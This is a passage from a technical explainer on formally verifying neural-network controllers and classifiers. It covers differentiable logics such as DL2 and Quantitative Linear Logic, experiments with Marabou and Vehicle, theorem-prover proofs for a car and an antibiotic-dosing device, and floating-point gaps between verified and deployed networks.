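$$\lambda \;\propto\; \frac{\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\Phi \rVert}$$

This removes a number the engineer would otherwise have to guess. It also assumes that the data and the requirement should have similar influence, which may be wrong for a safety requirement.

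An engineer can include the logical loss from the start of training, or train on the data first and use the requirement only for a final round of adjustment. Daggitt and colleagues describe both options for Vehicle.

### Training guarantees nothing

A network trained this way may still violate the requirement, because the search can miss the worst input. Even when the search finds that input, the prediction loss may push the weights in the opposite direction from the logical loss, and training may stop before the logical loss reaches zero. Daggitt and colleagues say that this kind of training does not ensure that the network satisfies the specification, and that how to ensure it remains an open problem.

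*Certified training* is a stronger method that minimises a provable upper bound on the worst loss over the whole region, but it handles fewer kinds of properties, mainly robustness around known examples.

Engineers who train with a logical loss therefore still need the verifier. They usually work in a loop known as *continuous verification*, in which they train with the loss, run the queries, and train again if the verifier finds a counterexample. Between rounds, they may change the logic, $\lambda$, the search or the schedule, while the specification stays the same.

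## Whether the loss and the query agree, in theory and in experiments

Training, checking and retraining in a loop makes progress only if lowering the logical loss makes the verifier less likely to find a counterexample. This requires the loss and the queries to concern the same requirement, which a shared specification ensures. The size of the loss must also help predict the verifier's answer, and whether it does depends on the differentiable logic and on the search for bad inputs.

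### Training for one property and verifying another

"Robust" has several meanings, and Casadio and colleagues showed that training a network for one of them does not necessarily deliver another. Four definitions are common, each of which applies to all inputs in a small box around a known one:

- Standard robustness (the local robustness of earlier examples): the output moves by at most $\delta$.
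- Lipschitz robustness: the output moves by at most $L$ times as much as the input.
- Classification robustness: the right class keeps the highest score.
- Strong classification robustness: the score of the right class stays above a fixed threshold.

A network that returned the same ten scores for every image would have perfect standard and Lipschitz robustness but would misclassify about nine digits in ten. The name "strong classification robustness" is also misleading. With a threshold of 0.7, a network can satisfy that definition while giving the right digit 0.8 and a wrong one 0.9. Flinkow and colleagues therefore regard plain classification robustness as the stronger requirement.

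The difference matters because adversarial training improves standard robustness, while most work on verification concerns classification robustness. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) make this point in *A Generalised Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, and their digit classifiers illustrate it. Training for standard robustness with DL2 raised attack-tested satisfaction from 0.49% to 92.38% and lowered accuracy from 99.30% to 96.96%. Training with a fuzzy logic raised satisfaction about as much, to 93.04%, but lowered accuracy to 87.48%, so that network misread about four times as many digits as the DL2 network. A query for classification robustness would fail for every misread digit, since the unaltered image is itself a counterexample.

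An engineer who writes the training code and the query separately can easily use a different one of these definitions in each and call both "robustness". Compiling both from one specification at least makes the definitions match.

### What the proofs cover

Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that, in exact real arithmetic, the queries correctly determine whether the specification holds. Fischer and colleagues proved that the DL2 loss is zero if and only if the constraint holds. Together, these results make the loss and the queries equivalent in the sense that the worst DL2 loss anywhere in the region is zero if and only if no query has a solution.

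The equivalence leaves out most of what happens in training. The training program calculates only the worst loss its search finds, which may be lower than the worst in the region. The equivalence also gives no meaning to a loss of 0.3, or to a fall from 0.3 to 0.2. A loss that is 0 when the specification is true and 1 when it is false would satisfy the same theorem, but gradient descent could not minimize it.

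In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), including Daggitt, call this kind of result "extremal" and consider it of little use because the loss never reaches exactly zero in practice. They want a stronger form of *adequacy*, the degree to which the value of the loss reflects whether the specification holds. They write that the link between lowering the loss and satisfying the specification has motivated much of the field but has remained largely implicit.

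### Three properties that no "and" can combine

Part of the difficulty lies in the connectives. An engineer would like the arithmetic version of "and" to have three properties:

- It is *idempotent*: "$A$ and $A$" has the same value as $A$.
- It is *associative*: the grouping of a long chain of "and"s makes no difference.
- It is *shadow-lifting*: it responds smoothly to both operands, so that improving either one always improves the result.

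In 2020, Peter Varnai and Dimos Dimarogonas proved that no operation on the real numbers has all three. With shadow-lifting defined as above, a proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that $\circ$ were such an operation. Then

$$a \circ (a \circ b) = (a \circ a) \circ b = a \circ b$$

by associativity and idempotence. The first and last expressions differ only in their second operand, which is $a \circ b$ in one and $b$ in the other. Since any change to an operand changes the result, $a \circ b$ must equal $b$. The same argument from the other side gives $a \circ b = a$. So $a = b$ for every pair of numbers, which is absurd.

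Every differentiable logic therefore gives something up:

| Rule for "and" | Idempotent | Associative | Responds to both operands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel logic: keep the worse of the two | Yes | Yes | No |
| DL2: add the losses | No | Yes | Yes |
| STL: the rule that Varnai and Dimarogonas proposed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Quantitative Linear Logic | Up to a known constant | Yes | Yes |

Varnai and Dimarogonas designed their rule for signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements on how a system behaves over time. Gödel logic, one of the fuzzy logics, gives no gradient to the better half of an "and", even if that half is badly violated and only slightly better than the other.

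Affeldt and colleagues used Rocq to check six logics, and a group that includes Affeldt has since formalised Quantitative Linear Logic in it as well.

### Soft connectives

Quantitative Linear Logic, or QLL, uses the whole number line. Zero or below counts as true and anything above zero as false, and lower is always better. The comparison $a \le b$ becomes simply $a - b$. DL2 replaces negative values of that difference with zero, while QLL keeps them. The soft "and" and "or" are

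$$a \wedge_p b = \tfrac{1}{p} \log\big(e^{pa} + e^{pb}\big), \qquad a \vee_p b = -\tfrac{1}{p} \log\big(e^{-pa} + e^{-pb}\big)$$

The number $p$ is the *hardness*. As $p$ grows, the soft "and" approaches the larger of the two values and the soft "or" approaches the smaller. At any finite hardness, both operands receive some gradient, and in an "and" the worse one receives more. For example, in an "and" of the values 2 and 1 at hardness 1, the operand with value 2 receives 73% of the gradient and the other receives 27%.

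In the earlier car example, with readings of 3 and 1, the controller's output must lie between −6.25 and −3.75. The QLL value is the soft "and" of the two limits.

| Output | Acceptable? | DL2 | QLL, hardness 1 | QLL, hardness 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | Yes | 0 | −0.56 | −1.18 |
| −4 | Yes | 0 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| −3.8 | Yes | 0 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| −3 | No | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Unlike DL2's loss, QLL's is lowest at −5, the middle of the permitted range, so training builds in a safety margin. QLL's loss also has a slope at every acceptable output except −5, so a program searching for violations can use the slope to choose which way to move the readings.

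The price appears in the third row, where hardness 1 gives an acceptable output a positive value, which reads as false. The opposite error occurs with "or". Take two false statements, each with a loss of 0.1. At hardness 1, the soft "or" is

$$-\log\big(2e^{-0.1}\big) = 0.1 - \log 2 \approx -0.59$$

so "one of these is true" reads as comfortably true although both are false. At hardness 5 the value is −0.04, still on the wrong side. It becomes positive only when the hardness exceeds about 6.9.

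For $n$ statements, the error in a soft "and" or a soft "or" is at most $(\log n)/p$. The soft "and" is never less than the largest value, and the soft "or" is never more than the smallest. If a specification's only connective is "and", as in the car's, a soft value of zero or less at some input therefore guarantees that the network complies at that input. If the specification uses "or", the soft value guarantees compliance only when it is below zero by at least the maximum error.

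Flinkow and colleagues prove that the errors vanish at infinite hardness, where a QLL formula is true exactly when its value is zero or less. The proof goes through the formula piece by piece, using simple facts about numbers. For example, the larger of two numbers is at most zero exactly when both are. One small disagreement with the verifier remains, because QLL does not distinguish "less than" from "at most". An output exactly on the car's limit satisfies the loss but counts as a violation in the query.

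### What the adequacy theorem establishes

Capucci and colleagues go further and give a logical meaning to every value of the loss. They build a system of proof in which each proof has a number, its *validity*, and the *provability* of a statement is the validity of its best proof. The axioms come from the network's outputs on one particular input. Their theorem is then

$$e^{-[\![\varphi]\!]} = |\vdash \varphi|$$

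where $[\![\varphi]\!]$ is the loss for the specification $\varphi$ and the right-hand side is its provability. A loss of 0 corresponds to a provability of 1, a loss of 0.69 to one half, and a loss of −0.69 to 2. (So provability is not a probability.) Lowering the loss always makes the specification more provable in this graded sense, at every hardness.

Capucci and colleagues call this the first quantitative adequacy theorem for a differentiable logic. It justifies reading the loss as a degree of satisfaction, but it does not predict what Marabou will find, for two reasons. First, the grading uses the same soft arithmetic as the loss, so the "or" above has a provability of about 1.8 even though both its halves are false. Second, the yes-or-no version they also derive counts any provability above zero as satisfaction. Since $e^{-[\![\varphi]\!]}$ is above zero for every finite loss, that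 version would pass the worst controller as well as the best.

The other reason is that the theorem covers only *propositional* specifications, meaning statements about one fixed input. It allows quantifiers over finite sets, such as "for every class", because these are equivalent to long conjunctions. It does not cover "for all inputs in this box", which is the part an engineer needs a verifier for. Capucci and colleagues plan to add quantifiers over inputs. For now, a numerical search takes their place.

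Engineers can already write QLL as a custom logic in Vehicle. One equation in the paper by Capucci and colleagues swaps the symbols for "and" and "or", so copying the formulas requires care.

### QLL and ordinary adversarial training

Classification robustness asks that the score $y_c$ of the right class be at least as high as every score $y_i$. In QLL this becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{p} \log \sum_i e^{p(y_i - y_c)}$$

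At hardness 1, this is exactly the standard cross-entropy loss for training classifiers. Minimising its highest value in a box around each image is the adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues introduced in 2017. At hardness 5, the formula amounts to multiplying the scores by five before calculating the cross-entropy, then dividing the result by five.

The match arises because QLL's designers chose operations already common in machine learning. If QLL does well on this requirement in the experiments, that may be because it reproduces a method known to work on robustness, while the other logics replace that method with something worse.

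### One formula for training and for Marabou

Flinkow and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether the loss and the query agree. They trained small image classifiers with seven differentiable logics, then checked each network against the formula used in training. The losses came from their Python library and the queries from Vehicle, which passed them to Marabou. The experiments therefore test how well a loss predicts the verifier's result, but they do not test Vehicle's own loss compiler.

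The measures are based on three questions that Casadio and colleagues posed. Verified satisfaction measures whether the requirement holds. If the requirement fails, attack-tested satisfaction measures how easily an attacker can find a violation, and a test on random inputs measures how often an ordinary user would run into one. Marabou was run on a random subset of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per case. Flinkow and colleagues repeated every training run with five random seeds.

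They also attacked each network twice, once with the loss from the logic that had trained it and once with a QLL loss, whichever logic had trained it. The results below are for classification robustness on MNIST, where each pixel may change by up to 0.2. Figures are percentages, with the standard deviation across the five runs after the ±.

| Logic used in training | Accuracy | Survived attack with own loss | Survived attack with QLL loss | Verified | Undecided after 30 s |
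|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | n/a | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gödel | 97.5 | 94.7 ± 1.6 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 ± 0.5 |
| Product | 97.6 | 94.3 ± 3.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 ± 0.6 |
| DL2 | 97.1 | 70.4 ± 34.0 | 23.1 ± 20.3 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 ± 32.8 |
| QLL, hardness 5 | 96.1 | 67.7 ± 4.0 | 67.8 ± 4.0 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 ± 28.8 |

Gödel logic scores highest of the four logics under attacks with the training loss, but Marabou could not verify any case for it. QLL scores lowest under those attacks, yet has by far the highest verified satisfaction.

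The averages hide a lot of variation between runs. DL2's mean of 10.4 with a standard deviation of 21.6 over five runs is possible only if one run reached about 49% and the other four were close to zero. QLL's verified satisfaction also varied widely, though its attack results hardly did.

Attack-tested and verified satisfaction can differ for three reasons. Marabou may time out on cases that satisfy the requirement. The attack may miss violations. Or the loss may have represented the requirement poorly, so that training never addressed the violations. The experiments only partly separate these causes.

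### How much of the gap is time-outs

Time-outs cannot explain the Gödel result, because Marabou left only 0.4% of cases undecided. In more than 99% of cases it found a counterexample, an altered image that the network misclassifies.

For QLL, time-outs could explain the whole 22-point gap, since Marabou left 30% of cases undecided. Some of those cases must be real violations, though, because the attack found violations for about 32% of images and Marabou for only 24%. This comparison is rough because Marabou was run on only a subset of the images. The QLL networks are therefore truly robust on between 46% and 68% of images. For DL2, the same reasoning gives a range of 10% to 23%, using the stronger of the two attacks for the upper limit.

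Checking a smaller region resolves most of the undecided cases. When Flinkow and colleagues let each pixel change by only 0.1, Marabou verified 88.2% of cases for the QLL networks and left 0.8% undecided. For DL2 it verified 38.6%, again with a very wide spread. Training on a larger region than the one to be verified therefore looks useful. In Vehicle, this would mean deliberately giving `epsilon` different values for training and verification.

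### How much is a weak search

The two attack columns use the same network and search algorithm and differ only in the loss, so comparing them shows how the loss affects the search. For the Gödel networks, survival drops from 94.7% to 0.3%, which means the search had missed violations that were easy to find with a better loss.

The Gödel attack was hardly better than guessing. The requirement held 94.7% of the time under the attack and 95.3% of the time at random points in the boxes. Fuzzy logics give every true comparison the same value, so an attack that starts from a correctly classified image has a gradient of zero. The QLL attack and Marabou agreed closely on these networks, so the Python library and Vehicle were probably not checking different regions.

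The same weakness appears in training with another requirement. Flinkow and colleagues photographed dice and trained classifiers to identify the three visible faces. One requirement was that the classifier never predict two opposite faces together. With Gödel logic and Łukasiewicz logic, another fuzzy logic, accuracy and verified satisfaction were identical, to the last published digit, to those of the network trained on data alone. The most likely explanation is that the logical loss had zero gradient wherever the program evaluated it, so it never changed the weights.

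Even the QLL attack, the better of the two, misses many violations. For the dice networks trained with DL2 on this requirement, it found no violation in 65.0% of cases, but Marabou verified only 13.5% and left 4.4% undecided. The attack therefore missed an existing violation in nearly half of all cases. Both attacks were fairly brief, with 30 steps from three starting points for the dice and 20 steps from two for the other images. A longer search might have narrowed the gap for every logic.

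### How much is the loss itself

The cleanest comparison uses strong classification robustness, which requires only that the correct digit's score $y_c$ stay above 0.7. This formula contains no "and" or "or", so the choice of connectives has no effect. The loss is $\max(0.7 - y_c,\, 0)$ in DL2 and $0.7 - y_c$ in QLL and STL. The two losses differ only once the requirement holds, when the DL2 loss stays at zero and the other keeps falling as $y_c$ rises.

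That difference had a large effect. On MNIST, with pixel changes up to 0.1, Marabou verified 24.2% of cases for DL2 and 93.4% for both QLL and STL. All three logics had perfect scores against attacks that used their own loss. For DL2, this means the loss was exactly zero at every input the attack found, although Capucci and colleagues object that a real loss never reaches zero. The guarantee still failed because it applies to the worst input in the box, which the attack had not found.

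The unclipped loss could help in two ways. It gives the search for bad inputs a slope inside the acceptable region, and it rewards the network for exceeding the threshold by a wide margin, which tends to make proofs easier. Separating these effects would require training a network with DL2's loss while using QLL's loss in the search, or the other way round. Flinkow and colleagues changed the search loss only after training.

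The 93.4% also guarantees less than it seems to, since strong classification robustness does not rule out misreadings.

### Clothes and dice

The other two requirements in the main results contain connectives. One concerns Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes and shoes. Under pixel changes of up to 0.1, the class of a clothing item must outscore every type of footwear, and the class of a footwear item must outscore every type of clothing. The other, the second dice requirement, is that the classifier report exactly one face from each opposite pair.

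| Requirement | Logic | Survived attack with own loss | Verified | Undecided after 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes and footwear | None | n/a | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| | DL2 | 99.8 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 36.6 |
| | STL, hardness 5 | 99.8 | 25.8 ± 11.9 | 35.0 |
| | QLL, hardness 5 | 99.0 | 87.2 ± 12.3 | 12.0 |
| | QLL, hardness 1 | 99.4 | 97.4 ± 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Exactly one opposite face | None | n/a | 6.2 ± 6.2 | 5.6 |
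| | DL2 | 90.0 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 6.5 |
| | Gödel | 85.8 | 2.9 ± 4.2 | 10.3 |
| | STL, hardness 5 | 41.8 | 10.6 ± 9.1 | 4.4 |
| | QLL, hardness 5 | 51.5 | 14.7 ± 10.3 | 5.9 |

On clothes and footwear, the attack results for the four trained networks are nearly identical, while verified satisfaction ranges from about 26% to 97%. The softest version of QLL did best, although its connectives are the furthest from true "and" and "or". This fits poorly with the idea that QLL works because it approximates the exact connectives well. But the differences between hardness levels are small compared with the spread, and this requirement uses only "and", where softness errs on the safe side.

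QLL did not solve the problem in the dice experiment. The requirement there combines "and" with "or", and more than four in five cases remained unverified under every logic. Networks trained with DL2 and Gödel logic did no better in verification than those trained on data alone, and possibly worse, even though they withstood 90.0% and 85.8% of attacks that used their own losses. Time-outs explain little of this. For the QLL networks, Marabou found counterexamples in about 79% of cases, whereas the attack found them in about 49%. The data set has only 340 photographs, 68 of them for testing.

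Flinkow and colleagues' full results are a little less one-sided than their claim that QLL consistently beat every other logic. STL necessarily matched QLL exactly on strong classification robustness. On the requirement never to report two opposite faces, the best STL version reached 82.4% verified satisfaction and the best QLL version 82.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

### How far the results extend

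Flinkow and colleagues used very small networks so that Marabou could finish verifying them. The networks had two convolutional layers, with four and eight channels, followed by two ordinary layers. Verification still took almost nine days of computing, while training took less than four. They describe the experiments as purely demonstrative and not representative of real applications.

Flinkow and colleagues also say that they cannot fully explain why QLL does better. Its range of values, smooth connectives and gradients all differ from those of the fuzzy logics, and the experiments do not isolate each factor. Gödel logic uses the exact maximum and minimum, Yager logic (another fuzzy logic) approximates them smoothly, and product logic does neither, yet all three performed about equally badly. The researchers also have no bound that would turn a measured loss into a guarantee about the requirement.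 Such a bound would be valuable because calculating a loss takes much less computation than running a verifier.

The comparison has two further weaknesses. It used the same setting for the automatic balance between the data and the requirement for every logic, although the best balance can differ widely between logics. It also omits ordinary adversarial training, the obvious competitor for classification robustness, where QLL's loss is a rescaled cross-entropy. The "none" row shows a network trained only on unaltered images.

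### The drone controller

The results for robustness and image classes may not carry over to controllers, which have few inputs and requirements in physical units. The nearest evidence comes from the 2025 experiments with the gliding drone, in which Flinkow and colleagues trained the controller on four requirements, one at a time. The controller's output sets the position of the drone's centre of mass, within a range of 0.012. The table gives the typical error as a share of that range, and the network trained on data alone had a typical error of 3.0%.

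| Requirement | Survived attack, data only | Survived attack, DL2 | Typical error, DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch down when far above the path | 34.38% | 98.44% | 5.5% |
| Moderate output when near the path at a suitable angle | 0.00% | 95.31% | 8.6% |
| Pitch up when just above the path, fast and pitching down quickly | 0.00% | 95.31% | 10.2% |
| Lipschitz robustness near the path | 0.00% | 71.88% | 15.4% |

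Fuzzy logics gave similar results on the first and third requirements and worse ones on the second, between 82.81% and 85.94%. On Lipschitz robustness, a fuzzy logic did better than DL2, with 93.75%, but its typical error was 18%. Apart from that error, all the percentages are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each was measured on only 64 test cases.

Nobody ran a verifier on these controllers. The MNIST results show how misleading attack-tested satisfaction can be by itself, so a figure of 95% here does not mean that a verifier would prove close to 95% of cases. Tests on random inputs, which do not depend on any loss, give some independent evidence of improvement. Compliance in these tests rose from 23.44% to 100% for the second requirement and from 0% to 100% for the third. Random sampling is also more informative here than on MNIST, because the controllers have six inputs rather than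 784.

As published, the third requirement defines "moving fast" as a forward velocity of at most −0.3 metres per second, but the listed range for that velocity is 0.97 to 3.49, so no drone within the range meets the condition. The definition probably should have named the other velocity, which runs from −0.61 to −0.04. The result stands if the mistake is only in the paper. If it was also in the code, the network learned to respond to a situation that never arises, and the test would still have passed because it drew its inputs from the same region.

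## From a verified network to the system that runs it

If Marabou finds no solution to either of the car's queries, it has proved a property of the controller, but the original requirement was about the car. An engineer can connect the two by using the specification a third time. Vehicle exports it to an interactive theorem prover, where the engineer proves that any controller with the verified property keeps the car on the road.

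### What the theorem prover receives

The exported file contains the definitions from the specification, still in metres, but leaves out the network. For Rocq, the lines that matter look like this, with the names from the earlier listing:

```
Parameter controller : Readings -> Change.
Axiom safe : forall x, onRoad x -> steersBack x.
```

The first line introduces a function called `controller` and gives only its type. The second asserts the property that Marabou checked. Rocq accepts both without proof. Daggitt and colleagues leave out the weights because theorem provers handle large networks poorly. They also know of no practical case in which a proof about the system depends on a network's internals.

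In Agda, the property stays linked to the verification result. Agda may recheck a file several times a minute while someone works on a proof, and running Marabou each time would be far too slow. Vehicle therefore looks up the stored result and confirms that the network file has not changed since verification.

### Why the car stays on the road

The theorem covers every sequence of wind shifts and sensor errors within the limits, however long. Proving it by induction requires a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. "The car is on the road" is too weak, because a car 2.9 metres from the centre line and sliding outwards at 5 metres per step is on the road but will soon leave it.

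A statement that works also takes in the velocity and the wind. Let $p$ be the car's position, $v$ its sideways velocity, $w$ the wind speed and $x_1$ the latest sensor reading, and require

$$|p + v + w| < 2, \qquad |x_1| \le 3.25, \qquad |x_1 - p| \le 0.25$$

The sum $p + v + w$ is where the car would be after the next step if the wind stayed the same. So the first condition means the car is heading for a point less than 2 metres from the centre line.

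Suppose all three conditions hold and the wind then shifts by $d$. The car moves to $p' = p + v + w + d$. Since $d$ is at most 1 in size, $p'$ is less than 3 metres from the centre and the car is still on the road. The new reading $x_0 = p' + e_0$ is therefore within 3.25 metres. Both readings now satisfy `onRoad`, so the person writing the proof can use `safe`. If $v'$ and $w'$ are the new velocity and wind speed, and $e_1$ is the error in the old reading, the algebra that produced the controller's requirement gives

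$$p' + v' + w' = \big(f(x) + 2x_0 - x_1\big) - 2e_0 + e_1$$

The verified property keeps the bracket below 1.25 in absolute value, and the sensor errors add at most 0.75, so the total is again below 2. All three conditions hold after the step. They also hold at the start if the car begins on the centre line with no sideways velocity, no wind and an accurate reading.

The argument uses the network in only one place, the bound on the bracket, so it survives retraining.

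### One translation for four theorem provers

For their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues used a new intermediate language to extend Vehicle's export from Agda to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra.

The main obstacle was that provers such as Agda and Rocq distinguish truth values that a program can calculate from propositions that somebody has to prove, while Vehicle's language uses the type `Bool` for both. For example, a program can calculate whether one reading is below 3.25, but a program inside Agda can't calculate whether the controller behaves well for every pair of readings, because Agda has neither the network nor a verifier. Vehicle uses a single type because machine-learning engineers may not know the distinction.

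The compiler reruns the type checker with different rules to work out whether each expression should be something a program can calculate or a proposition. The condition of an `if` must be something a program can calculate, while a `forall` always gives a proposition. If a specification uses the same helper function in both ways, the compiler makes two versions of it. Each theorem prover then needs only a program of under 1,000 lines to write out the result, compared with about 64,000 lines for the training and verification parts of Vehicle.

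| Theorem prover | How the verified property appears | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Agda | A statement that Vehicle confirms from its stored result | Uses fractions in place of real numbers, which is unsound for networks with functions such as tanh |
| Rocq | An axiom | Had no library for tensors, so the developers wrote one |
| Isabelle/HOL | An assumption that applies only within a named context | No link to the stored result |
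| Imandra | An axiom | No link to the stored result, and no standard library for exponentials or logarithms |

Isabelle/HOL's arrangement is the most cautious. If no function could have the stated property, asserting it as an axiom would make every statement provable, whereas in Isabelle/HOL the problem would affect only theorems that explicitly depend on the assumption.

Daggitt and colleagues proved in all four that the car never leaves the road.

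### A device that doses an antibiotic

The car moves in discrete steps, which makes the induction easy. The larger example in the 2026 paper, the vancomycin device described earlier, has continuous dynamics. Its controller must keep the current concentration plus the peak from the new dose within a safe limit. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Rocq that this condition is enough to prevent an overdose at any time, after any number of doses.

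Their model treats the body as a single volume of blood, $V_d$. The patient absorbs the drug at rate $k_a$ and eliminates it at rate $k_e$. At time $t$ after a dose $D$, that dose contributes

$$C(D,t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a - k_e)}\big(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\big)$$

to the concentration. The contribution peaks at $t^* = \ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a - k_e)$ and then falls. The device gives doses at fixed intervals, and the total concentration is the sum of the contributions.

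The proof adds one dose at a time and requires doses to be at least $t^*$ apart, so every earlier dose is past its peak when the next one arrives. From then on, the earlier doses together contribute at most $c$, the concentration when the new dose arrives, and the new dose contributes at most its own peak. The controller's property limits the sum of $c$ and that peak.

In the published example, $k_a = 4.5$, $k_e = 3.5$, $V_d = 10$ and the concentration limit is 30. The concentration peaks about 0.25 time units after a dose, and a dose of 100 adds about 4.15 to it. If the concentration is already 20, the controller may give a dose of at most about 240.

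Vehicle supplied the loss for training a small network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Marabou verified the network's property over the whole permitted range of concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Rocq checked the argument about derivatives and peaks, in about 1,200 lines that rely heavily on existing mathematical libraries. It also checked the approximations of the two exponentials, which Vehicle has to take as given. The device is therefore an example of all three outputs in use, whereas the car's controller was not trained with Vehicle.

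The Rocq proof holds for any distinct positive $k_a$ and $k_e$, but Marabou's result holds only for the values supplied. A patient who eliminates the drug more slowly would need another verification run and perhaps another network. The theorem also covers only overdose, so a device that gave far too little to treat an infection would satisfy it.

Where the two proofs meet, there is a tiny mismatch between the specification and the Rocq theorem's assumption, which a person had to write separately. Marabou handles strict inequalities poorly, so Daggitt and colleagues adapted the specification before verifying it. In the exported file in the paper's appendix, the dose must always be above zero, and it must be below 0.001 when the concentration is between 29.7 and 30. At a concentration of exactly 30, any positive dose takes the patient over the limit. The theorem assumes that the patient never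 goes over the limit, so the exported properties do not imply its assumption. The excess is less than 0.0001, which is medically irrelevant, and a theorem with a slightly higher limit would probably follow.

### Bounded time and proofs joined by hand

Reachability tools such as CORA and JuliaReach need much less human work because nobody has to devise a statement that can be proved by induction. They start from a set of possible states and calculate, step by step, a larger set that contains every state the controlled system could reach. However, the guarantee usually covers only the steps calculated. Daggitt and colleagues report that these tools rarely go beyond a few hundred steps and slow down quickly as the system becomes more complex. Such a guarantee may be enough for a manoeuvre with a natural end, such as a landing, but not for a car on a road of unspecified length.

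Samuel Teuber and colleagues had already obtained guarantees for unlimited time by verifying a network with NCubeV and the surrounding system with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. They joined the results on paper, so no program checked that the property proved in one tool was the property assumed in the other. One advantage of their approach over Vehicle's is that NCubeV accepts non-linear conditions, which several standard benchmarks need and which Vehicle cannot yet pass to a verifier.

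### What the proof takes on trust

A theorem prover checks every step that the person writes, but the conclusion about the car also depends on things it does not check:

- Marabou must be right that the queries have no solution.
- Vehicle must translate the specification into queries correctly. The soundness proof in Agda covers a formalised version of this translation, while the compiler that engineers run is a separate Haskell program.
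- Vehicle must export the same property to the theorem prover. In 2025, Daggitt and colleagues stated that they had not formalised the correctness of this step.
- The model must match the world. If a gust changes the wind speed by 2 in one step, the theorem does not apply.

The 2026 paper gives a written argument that the translation into the intermediate language preserves meaning, provided that the type checker and some other parts of the compiler are correct. The argument does not cover the last stage, in which Vehicle generates the code for a particular theorem prover.

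The published Rocq code for the car contains an error that seems to have arisen at this last stage. The specification rescales a reading with $(x + 4)/8$, but the Rocq version omits the brackets, so it computes $x + 4/8$, or $x + 0.5$. The Agda and Imandra versions have the correct grouping. As printed, the Rocq axiom concerns network inputs between −2.75 and 3.75, whereas Marabou checked inputs between about 0.09 and 0.91. A proof about the car could still succeed if its model used the same faulty function, but it would describe a car whose software rescales readings wrongly.

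Daggitt and colleagues consider the risk of such mismatches low because Vehicle's language is much simpler than a theorem prover's. That is a reasonable argument about the design, but a missing pair of brackets could still cause a mismatch.

### Proof certificates

A *proof certificate* is a record that lets a much simpler program confirm the verifier's answer, so nobody would have to trust Marabou. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains how a verifier certifies that no counterexample exists. It records its tree of case splits and attaches to each final case a list of numbers that can be used to combine the constraints in that case into a contradiction.

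The toy network from the start computes $y = \max(0, 2x - 1)$ with $x$ between 0 and 1, and the requirement is $y \le 1$. The query is whether any such $x$ gives $y > 1$. If the ReLU unit is inactive, then $y = 0$, which contradicts $y > 1$. If it is active, then $y = 2x - 1$. Multiplying $x \le 1$ by 2 gives $2x \le 2$, so $y \le 1$, which also contradicts $y > 1$. The certificate contains the two cases and the multipliers, including that 2. Checking the multipliers takes only arithmetic, even though finding them may take a long search.

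Marabou can already produce certificates of this kind, but its built-in checker uses floating-point numbers, so the check itself involves rounding. Cordeiro and colleagues describe another checker, written in Imandra, that calculates exactly but more slowly. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a format that uses exact fractions and does not depend on any particular verifier. The exponential growth of proofs with network size remains a problem in any format.

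Vehicle does not use certificates yet. Both papers by Daggitt and colleagues list them as future work, and the 2026 paper outlines how Isabelle/HOL could use an imported certificate to replace its assumption about the controller with a proof.

### The network that actually runs

Even a perfect certificate would apply only to a network that calculates with exact real numbers, which no computer in a car does. Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the verified network and the running one the *implementation gap*.

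Some of the gap arises before verification, because engineers have to convert the trained network to ONNX, largely by hand and without any proof that the copy behaves like the original. If they then deploy the original, they are running a different program from the one they verified.

The rest comes from floating-point arithmetic, where rounding makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, $(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)$ gives 0.6. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Software libraries also choose between algorithms for the same layer, or merge layers to save time. An ONNX file does not record these choices.

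Small devices often go further and *quantise* the network, storing its numbers with fewer bits, typically as 8-bit integers. For the car, an ideal output can range from −9.75 to 9.75. Eight bits allow 256 values across that range, about 0.076 apart, so rounding the output alone can shift it by up to 0.038. If Marabou verified a controller with a margin smaller than that, the controller could break the requirement once quantised.

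### How often real-number guarantees fail

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed, with examples for two verifiers, that rounding can invalidate a verifier's result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a verifier's result can be correct for the real-number network but wrong for the deployed one, even if the verifier handles its own rounding carefully. They also built networks that work normally in one computing environment and misclassify almost everything in another. Every verifier they tested missed some of this behaviour.

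Those networks were maliciously designed, so the results do not show how often ordinary networks fail. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines both kinds. For ordinary networks, Murray tested three normally trained image classifiers with a formally verified robustness checker that uses exact arithmetic. The checker's guarantees failed in floating-point arithmetic, but only for changes to an image between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in total distance. At the distances people normally test, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no failures.

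Murray then altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors. Accuracy barely changed, but between 0.25% and 7.9% of the guarantees at the normal distances were false.

Ordinary rounding therefore seems a small danger for a network that engineers trained themselves, as long as the network meets its requirement by a comfortable margin. Murray's checker helps to ensure this margin because it is conservative and rejects many safe inputs. Marabou searches for an exact answer and would accept a controller that only barely meets the limit. A real-number guarantee protects much less when the network comes from an untrusted supplier.

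### What current tools do about it

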